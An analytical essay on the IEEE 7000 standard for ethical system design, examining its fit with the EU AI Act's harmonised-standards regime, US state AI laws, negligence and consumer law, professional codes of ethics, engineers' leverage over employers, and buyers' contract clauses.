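The European Union's AI Act, published in July 2024, bans a few uses of AI and puts strict duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, which could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider of software that shortlists job applicants, for example, has to manage risks, control the quality of data, keep records, inform users, make human oversight possible, and ensure that the system is accurate, robust and secure. The provider of an app that summons a sales assistant would probably not have these duties.

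The Act describes the duties in general terms and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. The European Commission explained the procedure in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

1. The Commission asks one or more of the three recognised European standards bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) for a standard.
2. The body drafts it.
3. The Commission checks the result against the law and the request.
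4. If satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

Once the reference to the standard appears, authorities presume that a product made according to the standard meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. Before then, even a good standard does not have this effect.

Under the presumption, a company that follows a harmonised standard can point to it, while a company that uses another method has to show that its method is good enough. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, write that providers of certain high-risk systems can avoid an outside assessment if they apply harmonised standards. In 2023 an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice concluded that no manufacturer would take the commercial risk of not using these standards.

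A private standard can come under similar protection. In the *Fra.bo* case, which the Court decided in 2012, an Italian maker of copper pipe fittings had lost its certificate from a private German association. German law presumed that certified fittings were compliant, so although certification was voluntary, the company could hardly sell its products in Germany without it.

The IEEE isn't one of the three European bodies, so it can't put IEEE 7000 through this procedure itself. But CEN and CENELEC can adopt texts from ISO and IEC, and often do. According to Gornet and Maxwell, about a third of CEN's publications come from ISO and 73% of CENELEC's come from IEC. IEEE 7000 has had an ISO/IEC number since November 2022, so CEN and CENELEC could adopt it this way.

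### How well IEEE 7000 fits the AI Act

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, studied how well IEEE standards matched the Act's requirements while the Act was still a proposal. In a 2023 report, Soler Garrido and colleagues examined eight IEEE documents, including IEEE 7000 and drafts of 7001 and 7003. Two experts reviewed each document separately with the same questionnaire, then met to agree on a result. They scored its coverage of each relevant requirement up to a maximum of 1, roughly by multiplying breadth by depth. A standard that covered three quarters of a requirement in three quarters of the ideal detail would score about 0.56.

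| Requirement in the proposed Act | IEEE 7000 | Draft of 7001 (transparency) | Draft of 7003 (bias) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 0.56 | – | 0.56 |
| Data and data governance | 0.25 | – | 0.60 |
| Record keeping | – | 0.75 | – |
| Transparency and information for users | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Human oversight | – | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | – | – | 0.12 |

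A dash means that the experts gave no score, generally because the document covered the requirement only slightly.

The scores are expert judgements, and the team advises readers not to rely on them alone. IEEE 7001, the draft standard on transparency, scored lower on transparency than IEEE 7000 because the Act's transparency article is largely about instructions for use, while the draft is mostly about explaining what a system did and why. The draft scored highest of the three documents on record-keeping because it sets out detailed levels for accident investigators.

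The reviewers liked IEEE 7000 because it is prescriptive and focuses on a product. They compared it with ISO/IEC 23894, the guidance on AI risk, which is mostly informative and deals with risks to the organisation. IEEE 7000 requires a team to look for harm to the people a system affects and turn what it finds into traceable requirements. The reviewers also expected conformity to be easy for an assessor to check, since the standard specifies the necessary evidence in detail. The IEEE supplied the documents, but the Centre's own staff did the review, so this praise is more credible than most published praise for the standard.

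Researchers found two large gaps between IEEE 7000 and the EU AI Act. One is that the standard mainly covers the concept and development stages, whereas the Act requires providers to keep managing risks for as long as a system is in use. If a hiring tool becomes unfair after launch, the standard gives its provider fairly little help with noticing.

The other gap is that nobody checks which values the team chose. Teams following the standard are supposed to give priority to legal requirements, but they can use its process with very different sets of values. A provider could conform after ranking efficiency first and non-discrimination sixth, and an authority would still have to examine whether the system respected applicants' rights. The reviewers therefore wanted any European version to include the EU's values and the risks named in the Act, and to give them priority in conformity checks.

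The score of 0.25 for data governance deserves particular caution because it rests on informative parts of the standard, which contain no requirements. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a later brief from the Joint Research Centre, explains that documents containing only guidance and recommendations can't support a presumption of conformity. If European drafters copied those passages unchanged, providers might find the advice useful but would get no legal protection from following it.

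According to the same brief, the Centre expects standards for the Act to address risks to individuals, focus on products, cover a system's whole life, and contain clear, verifiable requirements. IEEE 7000 does well on individual risks and product focus but falls short on life-cycle coverage. As for verifiable requirements, an assessor can confirm that a team ranked its values, but the standard contains few criteria for deciding whether the ranking was acceptable.

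### What Europe has adopted

The Centre encouraged European drafters to use the best IEEE material, in whole or in part. In May 2023, Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues found in *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan in support of the AI Act* that the international standards then under consideration only partially covered the Act's requirements. CEN and CENELEC planned to fill many of the gaps with new European standards, which their joint committee, JTC 21, would write.

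The work took much longer than the Commission had hoped. Most of the dates below come from European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards for high-risk AI |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the first deadline |
| August 2025 | They miss the extended deadline |
| 29 May 2026 | Parliament and the Council adopt the Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation 2026/1744), which postpones the high-risk rules |
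| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act's other rules apply |
| October 2026 | The Official Journal cites the first harmonised standard for the Act |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules start for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules start for high-risk AI inside products that other EU safety laws already cover |

Lawmakers postponed the requirements partly because the standards, the main tool for meeting them, did not exist.

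The first harmonised standard for the AI Act was EN 18286:2026, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) dates the Commission's announcement to 19 October. The other requested standards were still in development then. So IEEE 7000 was not a harmonised standard, and following it gave a company no presumption of conformity.

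ISO status would not by itself give IEEE 7000 force under the Act. The Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001, the better-known standard for managing AI across an organisation, could satisfy the Act's article on quality management. It decided against this because the standard and the Act differ fundamentally in what they mean by "risk" and in the purpose of the management system. IEEE 7000 is closer to the Act on risk, which it treats as a threat to the values of the people affected. But it covers a different subject from EN 18286 and would have to compete with the planned European standard on risk management.

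IEEE 7000 would also fit poorly with the Commission's checklist for reviewing drafts. Under the checklist, requirements should concern the design and properties of a product, not a company's competence or resources. Tests should be reproducible, and the wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices. IEEE 7000 requires a team to fill certain roles and to rank values by criteria that several rankings could satisfy. The Commission can't apply the first rule rigidly, because a quality management standard is necessarily about the company. But IEEE 7000 leaves so much open to interpretation that it would still need a lot of rewriting.

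European drafters could still borrow from the standard without adopting it. JTC 21 has worked on ethical subjects the Commission did not request, including the competence of professional AI ethicists and the use of AI to nudge people. Outsiders would struggle to trace a borrowed passage, though, because CEN and CENELEC share working documents only with participating bodies. The public can comment only once a draft reaches the formal enquiry stage.

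The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that on 30 September 2025 the CEN-CENELEC Technical Board stopped registering AI proposals that had no direct link to the Commission's request. The pause was to last until the requested standards reached public enquiry. It would have blocked a proposal to adopt IEEE 7000 simply because companies found it useful.

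By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for makers of general-purpose AI models. It pointed them to a code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity.

#### Using the standard anyway

Providers may meet the Act's requirements by other means, so IEEE 7000 could still help them show compliance. From December 2027, the company that supplies hiring software to a supermarket chain will have to show that it identified foreseeable risks to applicants' rights and dealt with them. Its Value Register could document how it found the penalty for people with gaps in their employment, what threshold it set, and who accepted the remaining risk.

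The company would have to add a plan for monitoring the software after launch, check each paragraph of the Act for anything the process had missed, and be ready to defend all of this work. It might do this if it likes the method, but if it only wants to satisfy the authorities, it would be sensible to wait for the harmonised standard on risk management.

### Can a technical standard settle a question of rights?

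Europe has used harmonised standards for decades to show that products are safe. Under the AI Act, they are also supposed to help protect fundamental rights, such as freedom from discrimination. Gornet and Maxwell object that violations of rights depend too much on context for a standard to certify that a product is free of them, so they think a judge should decide.

Their main example is fairness. A fire-safety standard can set the temperature a door must withstand, and few people will dispute how to measure it. But fairness has many technical definitions, and choosing one can determine who gets hurt. Journalists said that COMPAS, a US program that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime, penalised African Americans. Its maker replied that the program was fair by a different measure, and both claims could be right.

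Suppose a program assesses two groups of 100 people. In the first group 50 people go on to reoffend, and in the second 20 do. The program flags 50 people in the first group, 40 of them correctly, and 20 in the second, 16 of them correctly. In both groups, 80% of flags are correct and 80% of reoffenders are flagged. But the program wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people in the first group who would not reoffend, or 20%, compared with 4 of 80 in the second, or 5%. Someone who cares about the reliability of a flag will call the program fair, but an innocent person in the first group may well disagree, because their risk of a false flag is four times as high.

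If a harmonised standard picked one of these measures and set a limit, companies below the limit would be presumed to have complied with the Act. Gornet and Maxwell object that such a limit amounts to an accepted level of discrimination. They also doubt that private bodies, in which industry has a large say, have the expertise or the democratic mandate to set it. They would use standards to define the available measures and specify how companies should calculate them and report the results. Regulators and judges would then decide whether a result was acceptable in a particular case.

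The Commission responds that elected and public authorities keep control. It reviews every standard before citing it, and member states and the European Parliament can formally object afterwards. But the Commission decides what to do about an objection, and Gornet and Maxwell doubt that it has enough staff and technical knowledge to examine every standard thoroughly.

The Joint Research Centre's brief offers a better reply. It accepts that a standard can't prescribe one measure or threshold of accuracy for every high-risk system, but a standard can require the provider to choose suitable ones by stated criteria and to produce evidence for the choice. Nobody at CEN or CENELEC then has to decide how much unfairness is tolerable. The provider makes that decision first, though, and has an obvious interest in a lenient limit. An authority should therefore treat the presumption as a starting point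 and examine the provider's reasons.

Standards can also become useless by avoiding hard choices. In her doctoral thesis, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, Gornet (2025) reports interviews with JTC 21's experts. She found that the standards bodies were being cautious and keeping their texts general, so the standards risked repeating the ethics charters they were meant to make concrete. She proposes standards for particular uses, where drafters can be specific because they know the technology and the setting.

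This is in some tension with the earlier article, because a standard for hiring software would be more useful if it contained a number, which Gornet and Maxwell wanted to keep out. American employment law offers a possible compromise. In 1978 US federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb under which a selection rate below four fifths of the best-off group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. An employer that shortlists 30% of men and 28% of women is well above that line, since the women's rate is 93% of the men's. The ratio alone doesn't prove that an employer is innocent or guilty. A European standard could likewise use numbers to trigger closer examination, though this would be awkward to combine with a presumption of conformity.

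IEEE 7000 mostly escapes the objection to harmonised standards, because it sets no threshold and chooses no definition of fairness. It is close to the kind of standard Gornet and Maxwell would welcome, one that spreads good practice and leaves the judgment to others. But this also makes it a poor candidate for a harmonised standard, because it gives a regulator little reason to presume that a company following it has complied with the law.

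### Who writes the European standards

In 2016 the Court of Justice held in *James Elliott Construction* that harmonised standards form part of EU law. In 2024 it ruled that the public interest requires the Commission to disclose such standards on request, although the standards bodies normally sell them. Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society group, thinks the drafting should be equally open. It wants to know who JTC 21's experts work for and wants consultants to name their clients.

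The European Commission (2025) first told the group that it was "not responsible for the content" that CEN and CENELEC produce. The group complained to the European Ombudsman, who opened an inquiry that September and asked how the Commission would review the standards, whether it had the expertise, and what it would do about deficient ones.

The Commission was more forthcoming in its February 2026 reply. It accepted that it must monitor the work closely, and reported that seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21. About a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts a year earlier and found problems with their level of detail and how they fitted together. But the Commission maintained that the standards bodies were responsible for technical content. It also argued that minutes and drafts aren't part of EU law, and that it had to refuse access to them to protect those bodies'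 commercial interests.

A JTC 21 questionnaire found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the participants, which seems to contradict the complaint that industry dominates. However, an "independent" expert can be a consultant with a large technology company as a client, and the complainant wanted to know about such ties. Head counts also don't measure differences in resources. Gornet found that experts from large companies often worked in teams, while academics and civil society experts struggled to find the time and money to take part.

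In an April 2026 letter, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, credited the European Commission with clarifying its role and efforts at inclusion, but still wanted to know whether it had legal means to make the standards bodies more open (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). On 27 November, she concluded by asking the Commission for more transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Ombudsman can't force an institution to comply, so the effect will depend on the Commission.

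The rules behind the system may change. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach (2026) reports for OpenForum Europe that by October 2026 the Commission had proposed a new regulation on European standardisation to replace the 2012 one.

IEEE 7000 compares quite well on openness, because its text is free, its list of voters is public, and the IEEE limits any one interest group's share of the ballot. But finding out who paid for the voters' time is about as hard as it is with JTC 21.

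### Laws that name a standard

A legislature can also refer to a standard directly. In the strongest form, it requires companies to follow the standard, which turns each "shall" in the text into a legal duty. In weaker forms, it tells companies to consider the standard or rewards them for using it. US states have tried the weaker forms with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001, which compete with IEEE 7000 for companies' attention.

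Montana's 2025 Right to Compute Act, for example, imposes a duty to consider a framework. An organisation that lets AI control critical infrastructure must have a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or another nationally or internationally recognised framework for AI risks.

Colorado's AI law, as signed in May 2024, went further and gave companies that broke it a legal defence. A company could use the defence if it had found and fixed the violation through feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review, and otherwise complied with NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or a substantially equivalent framework. The legislature postponed the law in 2025 before its duties applied, so the original clause shows how such a defence works but may not be one a company in Colorado can rely on now.

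Texas has a similar defence in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The defence can protect a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review, if the company substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised risk management framework for AI.

The phrases about other frameworks might cover IEEE 7000. A company could argue that an international standard with a process for risk-based design deserves recognition. The state's lawyers could answer that the standard isn't specific to AI, covers the design of one system and does little about risks after launch. They could also quote the British national committee, which noted in 2023 that the standard had not been widely used internationally.

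A company that wants a reliable defence will therefore choose a document that the law names. This could reduce the use of IEEE 7000, because if a firm has money for only one ethics programme, its lawyers will recommend the one that might help in court.

### Reasonable care

Even if no statute mentions a standard, a court may consider it in a negligence case. The person suing generally has to show that the company owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused her a kind of harm that the law compensates. Standards matter mostly in deciding whether the company took reasonable care, as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

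Such evidence is rarely conclusive. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugboats without working radios missed weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm. Few tugs carried radios to receive such warnings, but a US court held the owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful precaution. By the same reasoning, a software company can't defend itself just by showing that its competitors also ignore IEEE 7000.

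But the radio was cheap and its benefit was obvious. The judge in that case, Learned Hand, later expressed the idea as a formula: a company is careless if it skips a precaution whose burden *B* is smaller than the probability of harm *P* multiplied by the loss *L*. If the precaution only reduces the risk, *P* is the reduction in probability. Suppose the IEEE 7000 workshops for a product take 384 working hours at $60 an hour, or about $23,000, and the harm they address would cost $1 million. The workshops would be worth holding if they cut the probability of that harm by more than 2.3 percentage points. A claimant would have trouble proving such a reduction, because the trials so far counted the ideas people had and did not measure whether the finished products hurt people less often.

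She would have the same trouble with causation, since a team can follow every step and still overlook the problem that injured her. The type of harm may also be an obstacle, because negligence law works best for injuries and damaged property. An applicant whom a program rejected for having spent two years caring for her father would usually do better with discrimination law, if it covers her case at all.

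In court, the Value Register could help or hurt a company that follows the standard. It can show that the team looked for risks, consulted the people affected and chose sensible controls, but also that the team knew about a danger and launched anyway. The shop app's register records that up to one in ten customers may not understand what they agreed to. A judge might see that as honest risk management or as an admission, depending largely on how much a better consent screen would have cost. If courts use the register this way, some lawyers will advise clients not to write such things down, which would undermine the standard.

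### False claims of conformity

A company that says it follows IEEE 7000 may face legal action if the claim is false. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, which can include false statements that matter to customers. EU consumer law also bans misleading claims, and treats some as unfair in all circumstances. These include displaying a quality mark without authorisation and falsely claiming that a public or private body has approved a product.

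Suppose a retailer advertises that it designed its app "in conformity with IEEE 7000" but never ranked any values or consulted any customers. The claim is false, and the fact that the standard is voluntary doesn't excuse it. A competitor or consumer group could complain, and an authority could demand to see the records. If the retailer also displayed the CertifAIEd mark without earning it, the case would be easier to prove, because nobody would have to interpret the standard.

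Most real cases would be harder, because experts can disagree about whether a team consulted the right stakeholders. The retailer could also write that IEEE 7000 "inspired" its design, a claim that is nearly impossible to disprove. Authorities have limited staff and will usually pursue claims that cost consumers money or endanger them.

The threat of a penalty can still help enforce the standard against a company that has decided to claim conformity. It gives the company's lawyers a reason to check that the workshops took place and the register is complete before the marketing department publishes the claim. A company that makes no claim faces no such risk, so this part of the law can make claims of conformity more honest but can't make a reluctant company adopt the standard. It has more effect when a customer insists on a written statement of conformity, because a company that won't provide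 one loses the sale.

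## Whether professional norms make engineers follow it

A company under no legal pressure to use IEEE 7000 still employs engineers, and many engineers care what their profession expects of them. Four things would have to happen before this put pressure on the company:

1. *The profession agrees on good practice.* Engineers well beyond the 77 people who voted on IEEE 7000 come to think that a competent team finds and ranks values before it designs anything.
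2. *Training spreads the practice.* Universities, employers and certificate courses teach it, so a new graduate expects to see a Value Register on her first project.
3. *Engineers act on it.* They feel bound by the standard, or they cite it when a manager wants to skip the workshops.
4. *Departures need explaining.* A team that skipped the process has to justify itself to colleagues, clients or a professional body, and a poor excuse costs it something.

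Load calculations for bridges meet all four conditions. Every civil engineering student learns to do them, and an engineer who left them out would shock her colleagues and probably never get the bridge approved.

IEEE 7000 is far from being widely used, and nobody seems to have surveyed how many engineers have heard of it. Training is also unsettled for software engineers in general. *With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Betz and Penzenstadler, 2025) includes education and the development of standards among the challenges that researchers still have to work on.

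### The IEEE and ACM codes

Professional bodies' existing codes of ethics could give IEEE 7000 some backing. IEEE members agree to put the safety, health and welfare of the public first, to protect privacy, and to "strive to comply with ethical design and sustainable development practices". The IEEE added the words about ethical design in November 2017, when IEEE 7000 was still a draft, and the code doesn't mention the standard. A member could argue that following IEEE 7000 is the obvious way to comply, but because the code only asks members to strive, a member could also claim to have complied after spending an afternoon on a self-assessment list.

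The Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics is a better example of how professional norms could lead engineers to follow IEEE 7000. Under the code (ACM, 2018), computing professionals should follow "generally accepted best practices" unless they have a compelling ethical reason not to. If IEEE 7000 became generally accepted, anyone who skipped it would need such a reason. The code also calls for stakeholder review where appropriate and for extraordinary care with the risks of machine learning. Professionals should report signs of risk, and may have to "blow the whistle" if their leaders do nothing.

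### How the two bodies handle complaints

Anyone with personal knowledge of a violation can complain to the IEEE. A review committee gathers information, and the outcome can range from "educational interventions" to loss of membership, according to IEEE's *Member Conduct Committee*. The bylaws also allow the IEEE to censure members or revoke their grade.

However, the IEEE accepts reports only about its own business and activities, not about other organisations, "including the employers of members". It advises members who need help with an employer to consult their own lawyer or the employer. An engineer at the fashion retailer who saw her company fake its Value Register would therefore get no help from the body that wrote the standard. The IEEE's *Notice to Membership* (2023) reports one case in which the Board suspended a member for five years under the section of the code on treating people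 with respect. That case did not concern product design, though a single case can't show what the IEEE usually punishes.

The 2022 version of ACM's rules is a little more open to complaints about a member's conduct at work, because ACM expects members to follow the code in all their professional activities. Complaints normally have to arrive within 180 days. The chair of the ethics committee can drop a complaint, offer the member a way to put things right, or start an inquiry. If the member contests the result, the case can go to ACM's Council, where three quarters of all Council members must agree that a violation more likely than not occurred. ACM's listed sanctions include a letter of admonishment, a ban from its conferences or publications, suspension and expulsion.

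ACM may also decline a complaint if another organisation has a more substantial interest in the dispute, as an employer nearly always does when the dispute is about its product. The proceedings are mostly confidential. Communications of the ACM reports that some people want ACM to disclose more of its findings. They have a point, since other engineers can't learn from a sanction that is kept secret.

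A computer scientist who publishes at ACM conferences could lose a large part of her career if she were expelled, but a developer at a retailer might lose only minor benefits, such as a magazine subscription. Most developers can't be expelled because they belong to neither the ACM nor the IEEE. The world has tens of millions of software developers, many times the IEEE's membership.

### What a licence adds

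The threat of losing a licence supports professional norms in medicine mainly because it also applies to anyone who might replace a doctor who refuses to break them. If a hospital manager tells a surgeon to operate with unsterile instruments, she can refuse and explain that she could lose her right to practise. The manager can't easily find another surgeon to do it, because that surgeon would run the same risk.

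In the United States, a licensed engineer generally has to seal the plans for a public bridge, but many engineers in manufacturing work legally without a licence, and software developers almost never need one. The US council that writes the licensing exams introduced an exam for software engineers in 2013 and dropped it after 2019. Only 81 people took it in its first five sittings. In Britain, the Institution of Engineering and Technology's *Disciplinary Regulations* (2024) provide for investigators, a disciplinary panel and an appeal panel, but these deal with the institution's own members, and a developer can work without joining.

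Miklian and Hoelscher, two researchers in Oslo, suggest that industry-wide codes like those in medicine and law could set a baseline and protect workers. They consider enforcement of the ACM code weak. But licensing alone would do little to make engineers follow IEEE 7000. A licensing board would also have to treat skipping the standard as misconduct, and boards are unlikely to punish engineers for this when most of their competent colleagues skip it too. Licensing would shut out many capable self-taught programmers as well.

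### Does reading a code change decisions?

A code with weak sanctions could still work by changing people's minds. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* with 63 students and 105 professional developers.

The participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text. Everyone then faced 11 dilemmas, many adapted from posts on a programmers' forum, and chose between two actions or answered "unsure".

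The researchers found no statistically significant difference on any dilemma between those who had seen the code of ethics and those who hadn't, for students or for professionals. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal and involved software that evades a test. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code of ethics, 21 (43%) were willing to write the software, compared with 21 of the 56 (38%) who hadn't.

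The experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. With groups of 49 and 56, a standard test has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of around 27 percentage points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The researchers' correction for running 11 tests made detection harder. The comparison group had also read about strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared the code with a general appeal to ethics, not with the absence of one. It measured what people said they would do after a few minutes' reading. The result is good evidence that handing developers a code doesn't greatly change their decisions, but it doesn't cover the effects of years of training or a real threat of punishment. The researchers also cite experiments in other fields, several of which found fewer unethical choices when people had a code.

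In the background questions, 100 of the 105 professionals said ethical behaviour was definitely or probably important for success in an organisation, but only 39 knew that ACM had a code of ethics, which had existed in some form since 1972. IEEE 7000 is much newer and longer, so it would be surprising if more developers knew about it.

None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards had agreed to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. The researchers suggest that well-known failures influence developers more than principles do. Students who follow the news may simply be more careful, but a course on IEEE 7000 could easily test the suggestion.

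### What engineers do with their concerns

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication, but a more recent survey suggests the same gap between what developers believe and what they would do. *A New Digital Divide?* (Miklian and Hoelscher, 2025) uses answers from 421 developers in Silicon Valley and the wider Bay Area, collected in mid-2024. About 80% agreed that developers face ethical issues in their work, and over half had felt regret about the social impact of a project at their current company. When asked what they would do under pressure to restrict people's freedoms, for example by building a security feature that could be used to surveil citizens, 74% said they would still build it and 26% said they would refuse or escalate the matter.

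The 74% seems to include people who would object first, since one possible answer was to do it "without significant objection". The sample was not random, and some respondents may have pictured a lawful tool for the police. Even so, if three quarters of people would set a norm aside when their employer pushed, the norm does little to constrain the employer.

*It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) gives a better idea of why people comply. It draws on a survey of 115 people about their ethical concerns with software, and interviews with 21 of them. The participants volunteered because they had concerns, so the study can't show how common such concerns are, but it contains many detailed accounts of what happened next.

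Managers welcomed concerns that matched the company's interests. When one engineer reported an error in safety simulations for construction cranes, the company launched a big investigation because several cranes had recently been in serious accidents. A machine learning researcher worried that a face identification system would be used for surveillance. He told his managers that the team was too small to build it, and so persuaded them to build a less worrying system that only checks whether two pictures show the same person.

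Other engineers proposed fixes, but their clients or managers rejected them. One had to write software that rounded down the coordinates of properties, which would have denied some people access to certain types of insurance. He suggested a third answer, "maybe", for properties on the boundary. The client told him she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit. Another engineer objected to an app that tracked employees on their personal phones and proposed switching the tracking off whenever they left the site. His manager agreed about the privacy problem but refused the fix because it was too much work.

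As the mechanism requires, one interviewee quoted the organisation's code of ethics to senior managers to try to stop a job-matching app that didn't vet employers properly. The interviewee recalled a director saying that the aid sector was small and their career in it was pretty much over.

Money and immigration status made a big difference. People with savings or no dependents found it easier to object, while someone on a US work visa might have to leave the country if they lost their job and couldn't quickly find another. Some participants found it harder to raise concerns because their boss was friendly. Refusal sometimes worked. One engineer refused to risk patients' lives with a rushed update to hospital software and told his manager to write him up or fire him, and management reconsidered.

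That engineer had bargaining power, which can partly replace a licence but depends on the job market. One of Widder's interviewees remembered that every developer he knew still had work during the 2008 financial crisis. By early 2026, developers were much more fearful and wondered whether they could find another job at all, according to the founder of a tax software company in IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026).

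### Time, a role and a record

Supporters of IEEE 7000 have a good reply to this evidence. With only a code of ethics, an engineer has to rely on her own conscience when somebody wants the feature finished. A written process gives her time set aside for ethical questions, a colleague whose role is to raise them (the Value Lead), and a record that managers have to sign.

It could also help people notice problems. *The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023), based on 40 interviews, reports that developers often don't realise how many ethical decisions they make. A team that has to fill in a row for every threat is less likely to make those decisions unknowingly.

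Some of the cases in Widder's study might have gone differently under IEEE 7000. An engineer working on virtual reality software suggested letting people operate it with one hand, and was told that "nobody asked for it". The team would have heard that request if it had invited a user with one hand to a workshop. The fix for the tracking app might have gone ahead too, because privacy would have been a requirement before anyone set the budget. The manager could still have refused to fund it, but he would have had to sign off on the remaining risk.

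The standard would have helped much less with the insurance software, because the client who didn't care was also the one paying. It would have been close to useless for another interviewee, who objected to his employer's entire business, payday lending. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) treats whether to build a product at all as a question of business ethics, which developers can't settle on their own. IEEE 7000 at least brings managers into that discussion, whereas a code for individual professionals leaves out managers who don't belong to the profession.

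No trial has measured whether engineers win more arguments with the standard than without it. The Value Lead role could also come to exist only for show. Ali and Christin (2023) recount that critics saw in-house research on ethical AI as a way to "tame" ethics and protect companies' reputations, and a Value Lead with no authority would be open to the same criticism.

### When the employer objects

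The employer provides the time, the role and the record, and can withdraw them. A manager who dislikes the workshops' findings can lower a threshold, give the Value Lead other work or stop using the standard. The standard doesn't appear to give the Value Lead a veto or any protection from dismissal. The IEEE forbids retaliation against people who report violations to it in good faith, but it has no power over a member's employer.

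The record is harder to take back because several people have seen it. If the retailer's managers ignored a warning in the Value Register, an engineer would know where to find the proof. But the register belongs to the company, and she could lose her job for showing it to an outsider. Under the ACM code, professionals should report risks, but they should also protect confidential information unless it is evidence of a violation of the law, the organisation's rules or the code itself. Even then, they should disclose it only to the appropriate authorities.

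In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. They accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety and feared that its communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. OpenAI said that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

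Whistleblower laws typically protect people who report breaches of the law, and ignoring a voluntary standard such as IEEE 7000 doesn't break the law. An engineer would have a stronger claim to protection if the skipped step had also led to a breach of data protection or product safety rules, but her claim would then depend on that breach rather than on IEEE 7000.

Employers can limit their own power over engineers to some extent, though those willing to do so are probably the ones whose engineers least need the protection. One participant in Widder's study worked for a company where nobody had to take part in software projects involving military use. A company that took IEEE 7000 seriously could similarly let engineers leave a project that skipped the process, and allow only the board to remove a Value Lead.

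### When AI writes the code

The interviewee who remembered 2008 thought that developers had a special responsibility to be stubborn about ethics, because "this work doesn't get done" without them. AI coding agents weaken that argument. If an engineer refuses to build a tracking feature, her manager may be able to have an agent write it the same afternoon. An agent has no licence or standing among colleagues to lose. The company that trained it may have made it refuse some requests, but the company chose those limits and didn't need the engineering profession's agreement.

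Professional norms would then have to influence the people who instruct agents and approve the results. Jan Gogoll, who researches ethics in agile software development, argues in an interview with bidt, a German research institute, that coding assistants make developers' ethical responsibility more important because the assistants don't understand the code's social context and take no responsibility for the code. He is right that developers are responsible, but a developer who approves dozens of changes a day has little time to think about the social context of each one.

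IEEE 7000 suits work with coding agents better than a code of ethics does. The team settles the values before coding starts and can turn many of its ethical value requirements into automatic tests that every change has to pass. Agents also make some excuses less convincing. The manager who turned down the tracking app fix because it was too much work would have had a harder time giving that reason if an agent could have built it in an hour. But the workshops would still take people several days, and as coding gets cheaper they will make up a larger share of a project's cost, so a manager who wants to save money may well cut them first.

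## Whether buyers make suppliers follow it

A customer can stop a manager from cutting the workshops more easily than an engineer can, because the customer can refuse to pay, while an engineer who insists on IEEE 7000 risks her job. Buyers could therefore make suppliers follow the standard without a new law, as long as they ask for it.

### How a purchase makes the standard binding

Suppose the supermarket chain orders custom-built hiring software for $600,000 (the figures here are illustrative). It would take four steps to turn IEEE 7000 into a duty for the supplier:

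1. The tender, which is the chain's invitation to bid, names the standard.
2. Bidders show how they would conform, for instance by naming a Value Lead and presenting a Value Register from an earlier project.
3. The contract repeats the requirement, because a promise in a sales presentation may not bind anyone.
4. The contract gives the chain a remedy for a breach, such as the right to withhold payment.

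The chain's lawyers could still waste all this effort with a clause like this one:

> The supplier follows IEEE 7000.

The supplier could argue that it follows the standard in general, just not on this project, or that it follows the spirit of the standard. The chain would have to prove otherwise without a right to see any records. Even if the chain succeeded, a court would normally award compensation for its loss, and the loss from the supplier's failure to rank its values is hard to put a price on.

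A better clause names a document and a date:

> The supplier shall deliver the Value Register for the hiring software, prepared under IEEE Std 7000-2021, by 1 March. Each ethical value requirement shall have a measurable threshold. The buyer may withhold 10% of the price until it accepts the register, and may end the contract if it has not received the register by 1 June.

Both sides can easily agree whether a register arrived by 1 March. The chain also doesn't have to prove a loss, because it already holds the money. But it can't set the sum as high as it likes, because courts in some countries refuse to enforce penalties out of proportion to the buyer's interest.

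Whether the clause changes the supplier's behaviour depends on how closely the chain checks. If the workshops cost about $23,000, a supplier that skips them saves that amount but risks losing $60,000, so on average it comes out ahead if the chance of getting caught is below 38%. A missing register is easy to notice, so the supplier will probably deliver something. But it could pay a consultant $5,000 to write a fake one and still save $18,000. To deter this, the chain would have to recognise a fake at least 30% of the time, which takes someone who knows the standard and has time to interview the people named in the register.

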